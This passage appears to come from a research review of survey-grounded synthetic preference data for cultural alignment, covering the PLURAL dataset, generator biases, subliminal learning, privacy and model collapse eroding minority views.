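One triplet is based on a survey answer from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The survey asks whether people have joined unofficial strikes, might join one or would never do so, and the triplet implies that she opposed them. The generator turned her answer into a question from a factory worker whose colleagues are considering an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents that month. The worker is afraid of losing the job. The preferred reply advises against striking and suggests reporting the hazards to the company or a government agency. The rejected reply argues that management can't fire everyone.

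Only the woman's profile and her attitude to strikes came from the survey. The generator made up the factory, the accidents and the argument about protecting the family's income. She might oppose strikes for some other reason, or make an exception when people are getting hurt. If so, the triplet contains response error even though it matches her survey answer. The other four triplets from the same question group apply the same answers to new situations, so they add no new opinions, and a country's 20,500 triplets still represent only 100 people.

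The researchers checked 50 triplets by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's answers. The invented details contained occasional errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan. The researchers also compared questions generated for similar respondents to check whether the models kept reusing a few scenarios, and only 3.3% of the pairs were very similar.

### Tests of the data and the trained models

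The first test was whether the synthetic data preserved differences between countries. The classifier guessed people's countries with 89.4% accuracy from their survey answers, and with 78.0% accuracy when the researchers retrained it on the synthetic replies. Variation within each country also stayed close to the original. However, the generators had access to each respondent's country and could have added stereotypes of national views. Stereotypes would also make countries easy to tell apart, so this test can't establish that the synthetic views are accurate.

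Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They judged the results against GLOBE, a study that surveyed more than 17,300 middle managers to rate 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and orientation toward the future. Each model answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Training on PLURAL reduced the average difference between a model's scores and its country's GLOBE profile by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the difference by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

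For India, the average error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94, so most of it remained. The five trained models also ended up far more alike than the five countries are, so part of the improvement may come from a general shift that would have suited any of the countries. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's, would help show how much of the improvement was specific to each country.

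People from India, Japan and Brazil also compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, without knowing which was which. They chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country's values with probability 0.66 overall. The probability was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result for Brazil was not significantly different from chance. When the trained models were compared with models trained on Community Alignment, the overall probability was 0.57, which was also not significantly different from chance.

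These figures probably overstate the difference that users would notice, because the researchers used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. The evaluators were also disproportionately young and male, and they judged which answer was typical of the country, not which they preferred. One Japanese evaluator described a society that values harmony and unity, then added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity."

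### Do real answers make the difference?

To test whether the survey answers mattered, Agarwal and colleagues built a comparison dataset for India from PersonaHub. They found about 1,300 personas that mentioned India and used the same three models and two stages to generate triplets from them. They then trained one model on 5,000 of these triplets and another on 5,000 from PLURAL.

| Training data | Average error against GLOBE | Reduction |
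|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| PLURAL, all triplets for India | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With the same amount of data, grounding in the survey more than doubled the improvement. But PLURAL's advantage may not come entirely from the respondents' answers. Its triplets take their topics from survey questions about values, while the personas seem to have come without any questions, so their triplets may have been less about values. A stricter comparison would give the generator the same respondents' profiles and the same questions but make it guess the answers. If that data worked nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from the questions, which developers can reuse without interviewing anyone. The existing comparison also covers only one country and one base model.

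*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) compared profiles based on people's posts on the social network Bluesky with profiles that a model had invented. The researchers used each set to generate training data for five models. The profiles based on real posts did better in 13 of 15 tests of recommending films, books and news, but they did not help to predict preferences in PRISM, the test closest to the problem here. The researchers attribute this to PRISM's format, which forced them to reduce the profiles to fixed categories. A language model wrote the preferences in both sets, so even in the Bluesky set only the profiles were based on real people's posts. Bluesky's users are also a convenience sample, and better profiles of them would not add the people who are missing.

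Using real answers creates a privacy risk. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a model on average answers from different regions and showed that an attacker with access to its parameters had a high chance of identifying a survey record's region. They tested protections such as randomly changing some answers before training. One version performed about as well as unprotected training, but only when it was expected to change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels.

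### When faithful data supports unequal rights

Some values in a representative survey conflict with what developers want a model to say. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to filter out these values. If a respondent said that bribery was justifiable or that men should have more right to a job than women, the generator wrote replies arguing for that position. The researchers leave it to others to decide what to do with such data.

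Their results may already show the conflict. Gender egalitarianism, one of the nine GLOBE dimensions, barely changed on average after training. They suggest this may be because matching some countries more closely would require less egalitarian answers, which clash with the safety norms already built into the base model.

The case for leaving the data as it is is stronger for publishing than for training. If a dataset's creators drop every answer they dislike, it no longer represents the respondents, and its users can't tell what people really said. Developers can remove triplets later, but they can't restore views that the generator never wrote down. However, a model trained on these triplets would learn to persuade users that men deserve jobs more.

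Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences as a target for AI. They argue that widely held values can seriously harm the societies that hold them. In their view, a model should aim for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to different values only where those limits allow. This would rule out helping users pay bribes even where bribery is normal. The approach gives less guidance on equal rights to work, because equality isn't one of its four commitments and laws differ between countries. A developer who wanted to protect equality would have to add it to the list, and couldn't justify that choice with a survey of existing opinion.

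The conflict is sharper in PLURAL because its instructions tell the generator to take sides. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish reproducing how common each view is from presenting the range of views people hold. A model trained to present the range could explain that many people in a country think men have more right to scarce jobs than women, and why others disagree, without recommending either position. This would require different training data, in which the preferred reply describes the disagreement. Such replies would be less useful to someone who wants a recommendation, such as the worker wondering whether to strike.

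### National averages and individual people

Survey data can also misrepresent people when the most common answer in their country is treated as their own. A simple comparison method in *ACE-Align* (2026) does this by taking every pair of answers to a survey question and marking the more common one as preferred and the other as rejected. A lead of 51% to 49% therefore counts the same as a lead of 99% to 1%. DPO then pushes the model toward giving the majority's answer every time.

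PLURAL avoids this by keeping its respondents separate. If 49 of the 100 people from a country hold a view, they produce 49% of the triplets on that question. But Agarwal and colleagues trained a single model on all the triplets from a country and compared it with a national average, so their results can't show whether it serves both sides. A correct average can hide large errors about each group, as in Hou and Wang's example of response errors that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani describe an extreme case in which a model swaps the preferences of two equally large groups and still matches the average exactly.

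Agarwal and colleagues recognize that a model risks stereotyping users if it defaults to the typical values of their country, and risks erasing national differences if it ignores them. With PLURAL's individual records, developers could instead train a model to respond to the values a user expresses, and use the national figures only to check that the training data contains the right mix of people.

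## How a generator's own biases enter the data

The generator fills in whatever a person's survey answers leave open with what it learned in training. If what it learned about Kenyans or older Brazilian women is wrong, the pairs it writes for them will contain the same mistake. Survey researchers have the best evidence on how often this happens, because they can ask a model and the people it imitates the same questions.

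### Tests against real survey answers

Early results were encouraging. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real participants in a US election survey, and the model reproduced some of the patterns in the participants' political answers. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), a review of such experiments, lists this one among the successes.

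In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 play survey participants and rate how warmly they felt toward various social and political groups. The average ratings came fairly close to the real ones. But when the researchers estimated how these ratings varied with personal characteristics, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, according to Hou and Wang. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared several models with 3,200 people and found that the models misrepresented minorities and made the members of each group too alike.

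Newer models and richer profiles have not removed these problems. In September 2026 Pew Research Center published a test of "digital twins", in which a model received each panel member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then completed new questionnaires as that person. Across nearly 300 questions from three recent surveys, estimates based on the twins' answers missed the share choosing each option by about 12 percentage points on average. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, by the same team, reports that the twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and that nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions.

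*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada, covering seven topics from health to crime. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than a crude alternative that gives every group the survey's overall average. The models did worst for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

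A model's estimates of group preferences can be less accurate than the overall average, even when the model correctly identifies which group is more in favour. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another prefer the faith reply. Using the average of 50% for both groups gives an error of 5 points for each. A model that estimates 30% and 70% puts the groups in the right order but is off by 15 points for each.

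Ratto also found that models exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others, and that different models sometimes distorted the same group's answers to the same question in different ways. So there is probably no single bias to subtract. A generator's biases enter the data in several ways, which need different remedies.

### A default viewpoint behind every persona

A model asked to speak for someone starts from its own usual answer and adjusts it. A simple formula describes what happens if it adjusts too little. Let $\mu_g$ be the true support for a reply in group $g$, $d$ the support the model would express without a persona, and $\lambda$ how far the persona moves it:

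$$\nu_g = d + \lambda\,(\mu_g - d)$$

The generated support $\nu_g$ equals the group's true support $\mu_g$ when $\lambda = 1$ and the model's default $d$ when $\lambda = 0$. The generated difference between two groups is $\lambda$ times the true difference. The error for each group is $(1-\lambda)(d-\mu_g)$, so any error is largest for the groups furthest from the model's default.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) gives a rough idea of how small $\lambda$ can be. The researchers gave eleven open-weight models (7 to 72 billion parameters) 15 demographic facts about a survey respondent and eight of that person's earlier answers, then asked for the answer to another question. The respondents came from two American surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. The researchers compared about 1,280 group differences in one survey and 1,270 in the other, all of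 at least 5 points. In the typical model, the median difference was about a fifth of its real size (a ratio of 0.21 in both surveys).

Here is what that ratio would do to two equally large groups if the generator's default were fairly secular, with 20% support for the faith reply:

| | True support | Generated support | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 22.1% | −7.9 |
| Group B | 70% | 30.5% | −39.5 |
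| Both groups, equally weighted | 50% | 26.3% | −23.7 |

The dataset has the right number of people from each group, but overall support for the faith reply is little more than half of what it should be. With $\beta$ at 0.1, exactly minimizing the DPO loss on this data would cut the odds of the faith reply to about a thirty-thousandth of their starting value, whereas minimizing it on the true answers would leave the odds unchanged.

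The formula is too simple for real models, which also reverse some differences, but there is still good evidence that a default leaks through. When the models had only the eight earlier answers, 22% to 51% of the predicted answers, depending on the model, would have had to move to another option to match the survey. Adding the demographic profile improved the typical model by less than 1 point, and a randomly chosen stranger's profile helped about as much as the respondent's own. Wang and colleagues also tried longer descriptions, using invented personas from the Nemotron collection with added details such as occupation and city, but the population estimates became worse than with no profile. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) surveys related work in which personas and examples also narrowed the gap with a target group without closing it.

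Generating more answers makes this kind of error harder to see. Suppose the true figure is 45% and the generator's is 50%. Hou and Wang calculate that a standard 95% confidence interval contains the true figure 81% of the time with 100 generated answers, but only 11% of the time with 1,000, because the interval narrows around the wrong figure. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues found the same problem when they compared 21 synthetic datasets about plant-based meat, generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, with three waves of human answers. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) explains that the synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing one another without becoming equally good at reproducing people. A developer who regenerates a dataset and gets the same result therefore has evidence that the generator is stable, but not that it is accurate.

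### When small differences become large ones

Differences in the models and questions used may be enough to explain why one study found flattened differences and the other found exaggerated ones, a seemingly contradictory result given that Pew's study and the one by Wang, Shan and Ku both used members of the same Pew panel. The way a researcher gets an answer out of a model also affects the results.

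The same model can understate or exaggerate the difference between two groups, depending on how its answers are collected. Suppose it gives every Republican profile a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement and every Democratic profile a 45% chance, while the true figures are 70% and 30%. Using the probabilities gives a gap of 15 points, when the true gap is 40. If the model instead gives its most likely answer for each person, all the Republicans agree and all the Democrats disagree, so the gap is 100 points. Wang, Shan and Ku used probabilities for their open-weight models, whereas a digital twin fills in an answer. Taking the most likely answer would also produce the nearly universal answers that Pew observed.

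*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of this kind by scoring how closely models matched the spread of answers in three surveys, with 100 as a perfect match. Models averaged 64 when they gave a single answer to each question, repeated five times, and about 80 when they stated what share of people would choose each option. Some of that gap arises because five answers make a coarse distribution, but asking for shares seems clearly better.

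Each pair in preference data normally has one winner. If a generator marks a group's likelier choice as preferred for every member, a 60% majority appears unanimous in the data. A developer could avoid this by asking the generator how the group splits on each pair and assigning winners in those proportions, but would still need to check the proportions against people's actual choices.

Models also exaggerate when they predict how people react to a change in wording or circumstances. Hou and Wang reanalysed two public collections of experiments, comparing the size of each effect GPT-4 predicted with its size in people. If GPT-4 did not tend to exaggerate, the predicted effect would be larger about half the time.

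| Collection | Effects compared | GPT-4's effect larger | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology and management scenarios | 578 | 68.4% | 60.1% to 76.1% |
| US survey experiments using text | 1,678 | 52.9% | 44.7% to 61.0% |

GPT-4 often exaggerated in the scenarios, but in the survey experiments it might not have done so more often than chance, since the interval includes 50%. These figures don't show how much it exaggerated, which matters in the second collection. In that collection's main benchmark, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects but a calibration slope of 0.56, so a predicted effect of 10 points corresponded to a real one of roughly 5.6. This suggests that a generator can rank effects well and still get their size wrong. The evidence about personas is only indirect, because the experiments measure reactions to a treatment, not differences between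 demographic groups.

### Too little variety within a group

A generator can get a group's average view right and still give all its members the same reasons for what they think. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the main arguments of humans and models using 195 *New York Times* debates, in which invited writers had answered a question such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. They had models from five companies write essays on the same questions. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. On cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to make everything sterile.

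The contrast with ordinary people is probably smaller, because editors who invite several writers to a debate look for people who disagree. The agreement among the five models is more worrying for developers. It suggests that mixing generators from different companies, as PLURAL does with three, adds less variety than one might hope.

Asking for variety helped up to a point. When the researchers told models to write essays that differed as widely as possible, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together covered 74%. Together they covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made but only 68% of those that a single person had made, and many of their new arguments matched none of the human ones. Only one of the five models included a religious view of cleanliness as part of a search for the sacred. More variety in the text is therefore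 weak evidence that it represents the people who were missing.

Variety is also lost in how people's answers combine. Hou and Wang point out that if a model answers each question separately from the same group profile, answers to different questions will be unrelated among people with that profile. For example, half the members of a group might be traditional, preferring the faith reply and wanting children to learn obedience, while the other half want neither. Separate generation would correctly give 50% support for each, but it would combine the answers at random, so half of the synthetic members would hold a combination that nobody in the group holds. Conditioning on one real person's answers, as PLURAL does, preserves the combinations among the questions that person answered.

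### Labels in place of people

When a persona does change a model's answers, it may shift them toward what outsiders say about the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explain that this is likely because writers seldom state their identity, so a model learns little about a group from text its members wrote on other subjects. Text that names the group often comes from outsiders. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people imagine blindness is like. The researchers compared models' answers with those of group members and outsiders, and found this pattern in several cases.

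To test whether a model follows the demographic label or the person, Wang, Shan and Ku kept each respondent's own earlier answers in the prompt but attached another respondent's demographic profile. The generated answers reproduced 36% of the real group differences in the inequality survey when grouped by the attached profile, and 12% when grouped by the respondents' real demographics. Among the real respondents, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold investments such as stocks outside a retirement account. In the generated answers, this difference was 51 points when respondents were grouped by the attached income and 2 points when they were grouped by their real income.

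Following the labels in a respondent's profile works tolerably for facts about people's lives, since income predicts who owns stocks, but it works badly for opinions. Given each respondent's correct profile, the typical language model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. A plain statistical model trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions reproduced 92% and 77%, so the language models mostly failed to use information that was available.

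The models were worst at reproducing differences by religion and ethnic origin, which are among the attributes that matter most for values. Catholic respondents were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models reversed this difference. Six of them also reversed a difference between Americans of Mexican and English origin on whether American ancestry is important for being truly American. Larger models did better, but even the best of the models tested, which included three commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of the differences in the inequality survey.

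Swapping profiles could also show whether PLURAL's national differences come from its respondents or from the generator's stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues could give the generator a Brazilian respondent's answers under a Japanese profile. If the replies looked Japanese, that would suggest that much of the national difference comes from the country label.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

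Someone who knows what to look for can see the biases described so far in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on biases that aren't visible there. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences. The share of its answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%.

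The explanation depends on the two models' having the same starting point. Suppose the owl-loving model differs from the original by a small change in parameters, $\Delta$, and let $J$ describe how its outputs on the number prompts respond to each parameter. Its outputs then differ from the original's by about $J\Delta$. A copy trained to imitate them by reducing squared error takes its first step in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

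$$\Delta^\top \left(J^\top J\,\Delta\right) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The copy therefore moves toward the owl-loving model, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. The same parameter change has a different effect in a model with a different starting point, and the researchers generally found no transfer between unrelated models.

Later work makes the effect look both more fragile and more general. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the transfer to a small number of tokens where models with different biases would have produced different output. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the transfer. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) showed that selecting ordinary preference pairs by how a model with a given trait would score them could instil the trait in other models,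 even when the pairs did not mention the trait and the models had a different architecture.

The original mechanism is a minor worry for PLURAL, because the researchers trained a Llama model on text generated by three other model families. The risk is greater for a company that uses one version of its model to write data for the next. If the generator acquired a leaning in fine-tuning, filtering out opinionated text may not remove that leaning. Selection is a more general concern, since many pipelines let a model choose which pairs to keep. The original experiments dealt with favourite animals and trees and with harmful behaviour, so they do not show whether, or how much, a population's religious or political values could shift by this route.

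### What real people's answers can add

The most favourable results for simulation come from giving the model much more information about each person. Park and colleagues, in work they revised in November 2026, built simulations of 1,052 American adults and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey that the models had not been shown. Hou and Wang report the accuracy:

| Information about each person | Share of answers predicted correctly |
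|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, given a second time | 79.5% |

People don't always repeat their own answers, so 79.5% is a more sensible benchmark than 100%. By that benchmark, the interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap that demographics had left. They also reduced several kinds of distortion, but helped less with predicting economic choices made for real money.

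I would not read this as a general licence for digital twins, and other tests are less kind to them.

Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. Pew's twins also had their panel members' earlier answers. The difference may lie in how relevant the earlier answers are to the new question, since an interview about someone's whole life covers more topics than eight answers about inequality.

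A model's answers can be corrected with a small amount of human data. Using questions with known human answers, Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the share of people who chose each option from the share the model gave it. If the model tends to give 60% where the true figure is 25%, the regression lowers similar figures in its answers to new questions. This improved the match with human answers in about 95% of the settings they tried, by 16.3% on average. Between one and ten example distributions could be enough to fit the regression.

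Most of that gain seems to have little to do with demographic groups. After the correction, prompts that named a group scored between 84.7 and 86.2 on average, depending on the method, and prompts that named none scored between 84.6 and 85.1. The regression mainly captured how people in general spread their answers. It applied the same adjustment to every group in a survey, which made the match worse for some groups.

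So groups with no data of their own get the weakest form of simulation. A developer can interview Americans at length and apply the regression fitted to their data to Kenyans, but the generator's errors may differ between the two groups. Hou and Wang cite a comparison across 74 countries in which synthetic answers agreed with human ones on 77.8% of demographic associations and 48.1% of cultural dimensions. They also cite work in Egypt and the US that found larger errors for under-represented people and culturally sensitive questions. Without any data from the missing group, the developer can't tell an accurate simulation from a fluent stereotype. Even a small sample would show how far off the generator is and could help correct it.

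### Speaking for people nobody asked

Some critics would object to simulation even if it were accurate. Pew Research Center doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion, and *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) quotes the reason given by Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation: "Polling is fundamentally about humans — what they're thinking and experiencing." Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* quotes Weatherby and Recht, who add that invented answers can influence the public opinion they are supposed to report. This worry is stronger for training data, because a chatbot would repeat the invented opinions to the people it attributes them to.

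A survey participant can refuse a question, change their mind or complain that the question misses the point, but a synthetic respondent does none of this on their behalf. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on the public comments that US agencies must invite on proposed rules, shows the last of these losses. Commenters choose what to discuss and concentrate on a few provisions, while the models spread their points almost evenly. The models' points agreed most with government and industry. They changed very little when the researchers told the models whom to speak for, so naming a group did little to bring out the issues it wanted to raise.

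Using real records improves accuracy but creates problems of consent and privacy. The Brazilian woman behind PLURAL's strike example told an interviewer what she thought of unofficial strikes, but she didn't agree to have her answers used to advise a factory worker after two accidents. In the inequality survey, Wang and colleagues found that four demographic facts and eight answers could single out 90% of respondents in the public data file. The models' answers were least faithful for religion and ethnic origin, the attributes with the most legal protection.

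Defenders of simulated data reply that leaving people out also decides for them. If a dataset contains no Kenyans, the model will still answer Kenyan users with whatever values it learned elsewhere. Reweighting also lacks consent, since the people represented by a volunteer with a survey weight of 6 never agreed to it. Defenders therefore consider a rough simulation better than leaving a group out, especially when developers can't recruit its members soon.

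This is a fair point against doing nothing, but the comparison with weighting is imperfect. The volunteer belongs to the group, at least on the attributes used for weighting, and really holds the opinion that gets counted six times. A generator may give an answer that no member of the group would give, and Ratto's results suggest that for disadvantaged groups this can be worse than assuming they think like everybody else. The argument works better for synthetic *candidates* than for synthetic votes. If a generator writes a response that a religious Kenyan might want, and Kenyans then choose between it and the alternatives, they can reject it. They lose that chance if the generator also marks the response as preferred.

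## Whether repeated training on synthetic data erases minority views

A generator's biases harm a model the first time a developer trains it on the generator's data. When models train on the output of earlier models over several rounds, they also gradually lose content, a process researchers call collapse. Rare content disappears first, and in the extreme case the models produce nearly the same thing every time. Minority views are rare content, so they seem most at risk.

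### How a view disappears by chance

Collapse doesn't require a biased generator. Small samples are enough. Suppose 1% of people hold a certain view, and a developer collects 100 answers at random and trains a model that reproduces their mix exactly. The chance that nobody in the sample holds the view is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A view can become more or less common by chance from one round to the next, as long as the model still sometimes expresses it. Once the model stops expressing it entirely, none of the 100 answers it writes to train the next model will contain the view, and it can't return in later rounds.

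Overall variety shrinks much more slowly. Let $V$ be the probability that two answers drawn at random from a model express different views. Each answer from the next model copies one of the $N$ answers it trained on. Two answers copy the same one with probability $1/N$, and then they agree. Otherwise they copy two separate answers from the previous model, which differ with probability $V$. If each round's data replaces the last, then on average

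$$V_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V_t$$

With 100 answers per round, variety takes 69 rounds to halve. The 1% view usually disappears long before that:

| Rounds | Chance that the 1% view has gone | Average variety left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 53% | 98% |
| 5 | 73% | 95% |
| 10 | 84% | 90% |

An auditor who tracked only overall variety would see little wrong after ten rounds.

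Larger samples are much less likely to lose a minority view. With 1,000 answers, the chance of missing the 1% view in one round is about 1 in 23,000. But this chance depends on the number of independent opinions, which can be far smaller than the number of training examples. PLURAL has only 100 respondents per country, so a view held by 1% of Brazilians has roughly a 37% chance of being absent from the Brazilian data before any model has trained on it.

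Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that this process always ends with a single view, and that each view's chance of surviving equals its original share. The 1% view would take over in one run out of 100 and vanish in the other 99, so its average share across runs would stay at 1%.

In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected number of training rounds before only one view remains is proportional to the number of examples per round multiplied by the entropy of the starting mix (a measure of its variety). With millions of examples, that means millions of rounds. They conclude that total collapse is hardly a present threat if one takes this simple model at face value, though they note that rare content disappears sooner.

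### Why the main experiments seem to disagree

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. Later models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of it each round. The generated passages drifted toward those the first model was most likely to produce, but they also included some that the first model would never have written, because errors accumulated.

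Their use of beam search to generate text probably sped up the narrowing, because it looks for the most likely continuation and so passes over rarer ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors grew faster when they sampled text with less randomness.

Their main finding was that the outcome depends on what happens to the old data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, then trained new ones on the output, for several rounds. Replacing the data each time made the models worse. Keeping the original stories and adding each new batch to the pile did not. In a simplified mathematical model, linear regression, they could calculate the error exactly. If $E_1$ is the error after the first round, the error after round $n$ is

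$$\text{replacing: } E_1 \times n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } E_1 \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; 1.65\,E_1$$

Over ten rounds, the squared error grows by a factor of 10 if each new batch of synthetic data replaces the earlier data, and by a factor of 1.55 if it is added to the earlier data. When data accumulates, the batch added in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error.

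By the same arithmetic, if each model trains on the 100 human answers plus everything earlier models wrote, average variety never falls below about 98% of its starting value. Any view in the original sample stays in the data permanently, but views the sample missed are still lost.

But a low average error can hide the loss of rare content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on celebrity faces. With accumulated data, the models still produced both men and women after several rounds, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. If the same happened with opinions, a model might still produce both religious and secular replies but lose the views of smaller denominations.

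Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds much more pessimistic: synthetic data can cause collapse even if it makes up only 1% of the training data. They studied one round of training on a mixture, again using linear regression. With plenty of data, the error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of quantities the model has to learn, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the answers, $p$ the synthetic share, and $c^2$ the average squared difference between the synthetic answers and the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. By collapse, Dohmatob and colleagues mean that extra data eventually stops helping.

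The second term is response error. If a generator overstates support for the faith reply by 20 points and writes 10% of the data, the overall figure is 2 points too high, however many pairs the developer collects. Giving synthetic examples a lower weight reduces this error, but only a weight close to zero removes it. The 1% result is less alarming than it sounds, because the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of $c^2$. The researchers also tested GPT-2 on children's stories mixed with good synthetic ones. The synthetic stories slowed the improvement from extra data, but the researchers predicted a plateau rather than observing one.

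The results are compatible once their assumptions are side by side:

| | Human data | Generator's errors | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Replaced, or 10% kept | Chance and imperfect learning, over many rounds | Rare content disappears, then most variety |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Kept, with synthetic data added | Random noise around what the last model learned | Error keeps growing |
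| Dohmatob and colleagues | Mixed with synthetic data at a fixed share | A consistent difference from the truth | More data stops reducing error |

Keeping the human data controls errors that come from chance. It does much less about a generator that is consistently wrong in one direction.

Researchers still disagreed about model collapse in 2026, partly over how to define it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the warning that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome of repeated training depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the growth of the dataset. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts any model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural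 data. A model can collapse in a single round by that standard, but not under Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition.

There is more agreement that rare content is at risk. In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) accept much of Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of exaggerated claims, but argue that the reassuring timescales for collapse assume abundant real data. Communities with little text online lack such data. Because generated text is easy to produce, it may soon make up a larger share of the text in their languages than in English, and collapse would then reach them first.

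The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Jarvis and colleagues tested how GPT-2, a small English-centred model, responded to several European and Asian languages after they added generated sentences, and they call the test preliminary. They also cite an experiment closer to the question of values, in which GPT-2 was fine-tuned repeatedly, starting with a politically balanced set of US news, and still came to favour right-leaning media.

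### Filtering by one preference or several

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They usually generate several candidates and keep the ones that score best, and this selection affects which views remain in the data more than chance does.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analysed a loop of this kind. In each round the model writes a set of candidates, a preference picks one, and the next model trains on the selected replies. The preference varies: with probability $q$ it is that of one group, with reward $r_1$, and otherwise that of another, with reward $r_2$. If there are many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of a reply $x$ by

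$$q\,a(x) + (1-q)\,b(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is $e^{r_1(x)}$ divided by its current average over all the model's replies, and $b(x)$ is the same ratio for $r_2$.

With only one preference, each round of training moves the model further toward the replies that preference favours. If the faith reply scores one point higher than the secular one, its odds are multiplied by about 2.7 each round. Starting from an even split, they reach 148 to 1 after five rounds. A larger dataset won't prevent this, because the shift isn't due to sampling error.

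Two preferences can hold each other in check. Suppose a majority group, which makes a share $q$ of the selections, prefers the faith reply by $\Delta$ points, and a minority prefers the secular reply by the same margin. Setting the change from one round to the next to zero gives the secular reply's long-run share:

$$\frac{(1-q) - q\,e^{-\Delta}}{1 - e^{-\Delta}}$$

If this is negative, the secular reply dies out. The outcome depends heavily on how strongly the two groups disagree:

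| Points by which each group prefers its own reply | Long-run share, minority makes 30% of selections | Long-run share, minority makes 5% of selections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 28% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 30% | 4.4% |

When preferences are weak, the majority sometimes picks the secular reply and the minority sometimes picks the faith reply. The majority makes more selections, so these crossovers help the faith reply most. A small minority's favourite reply survives only if the majority hardly ever chooses it.

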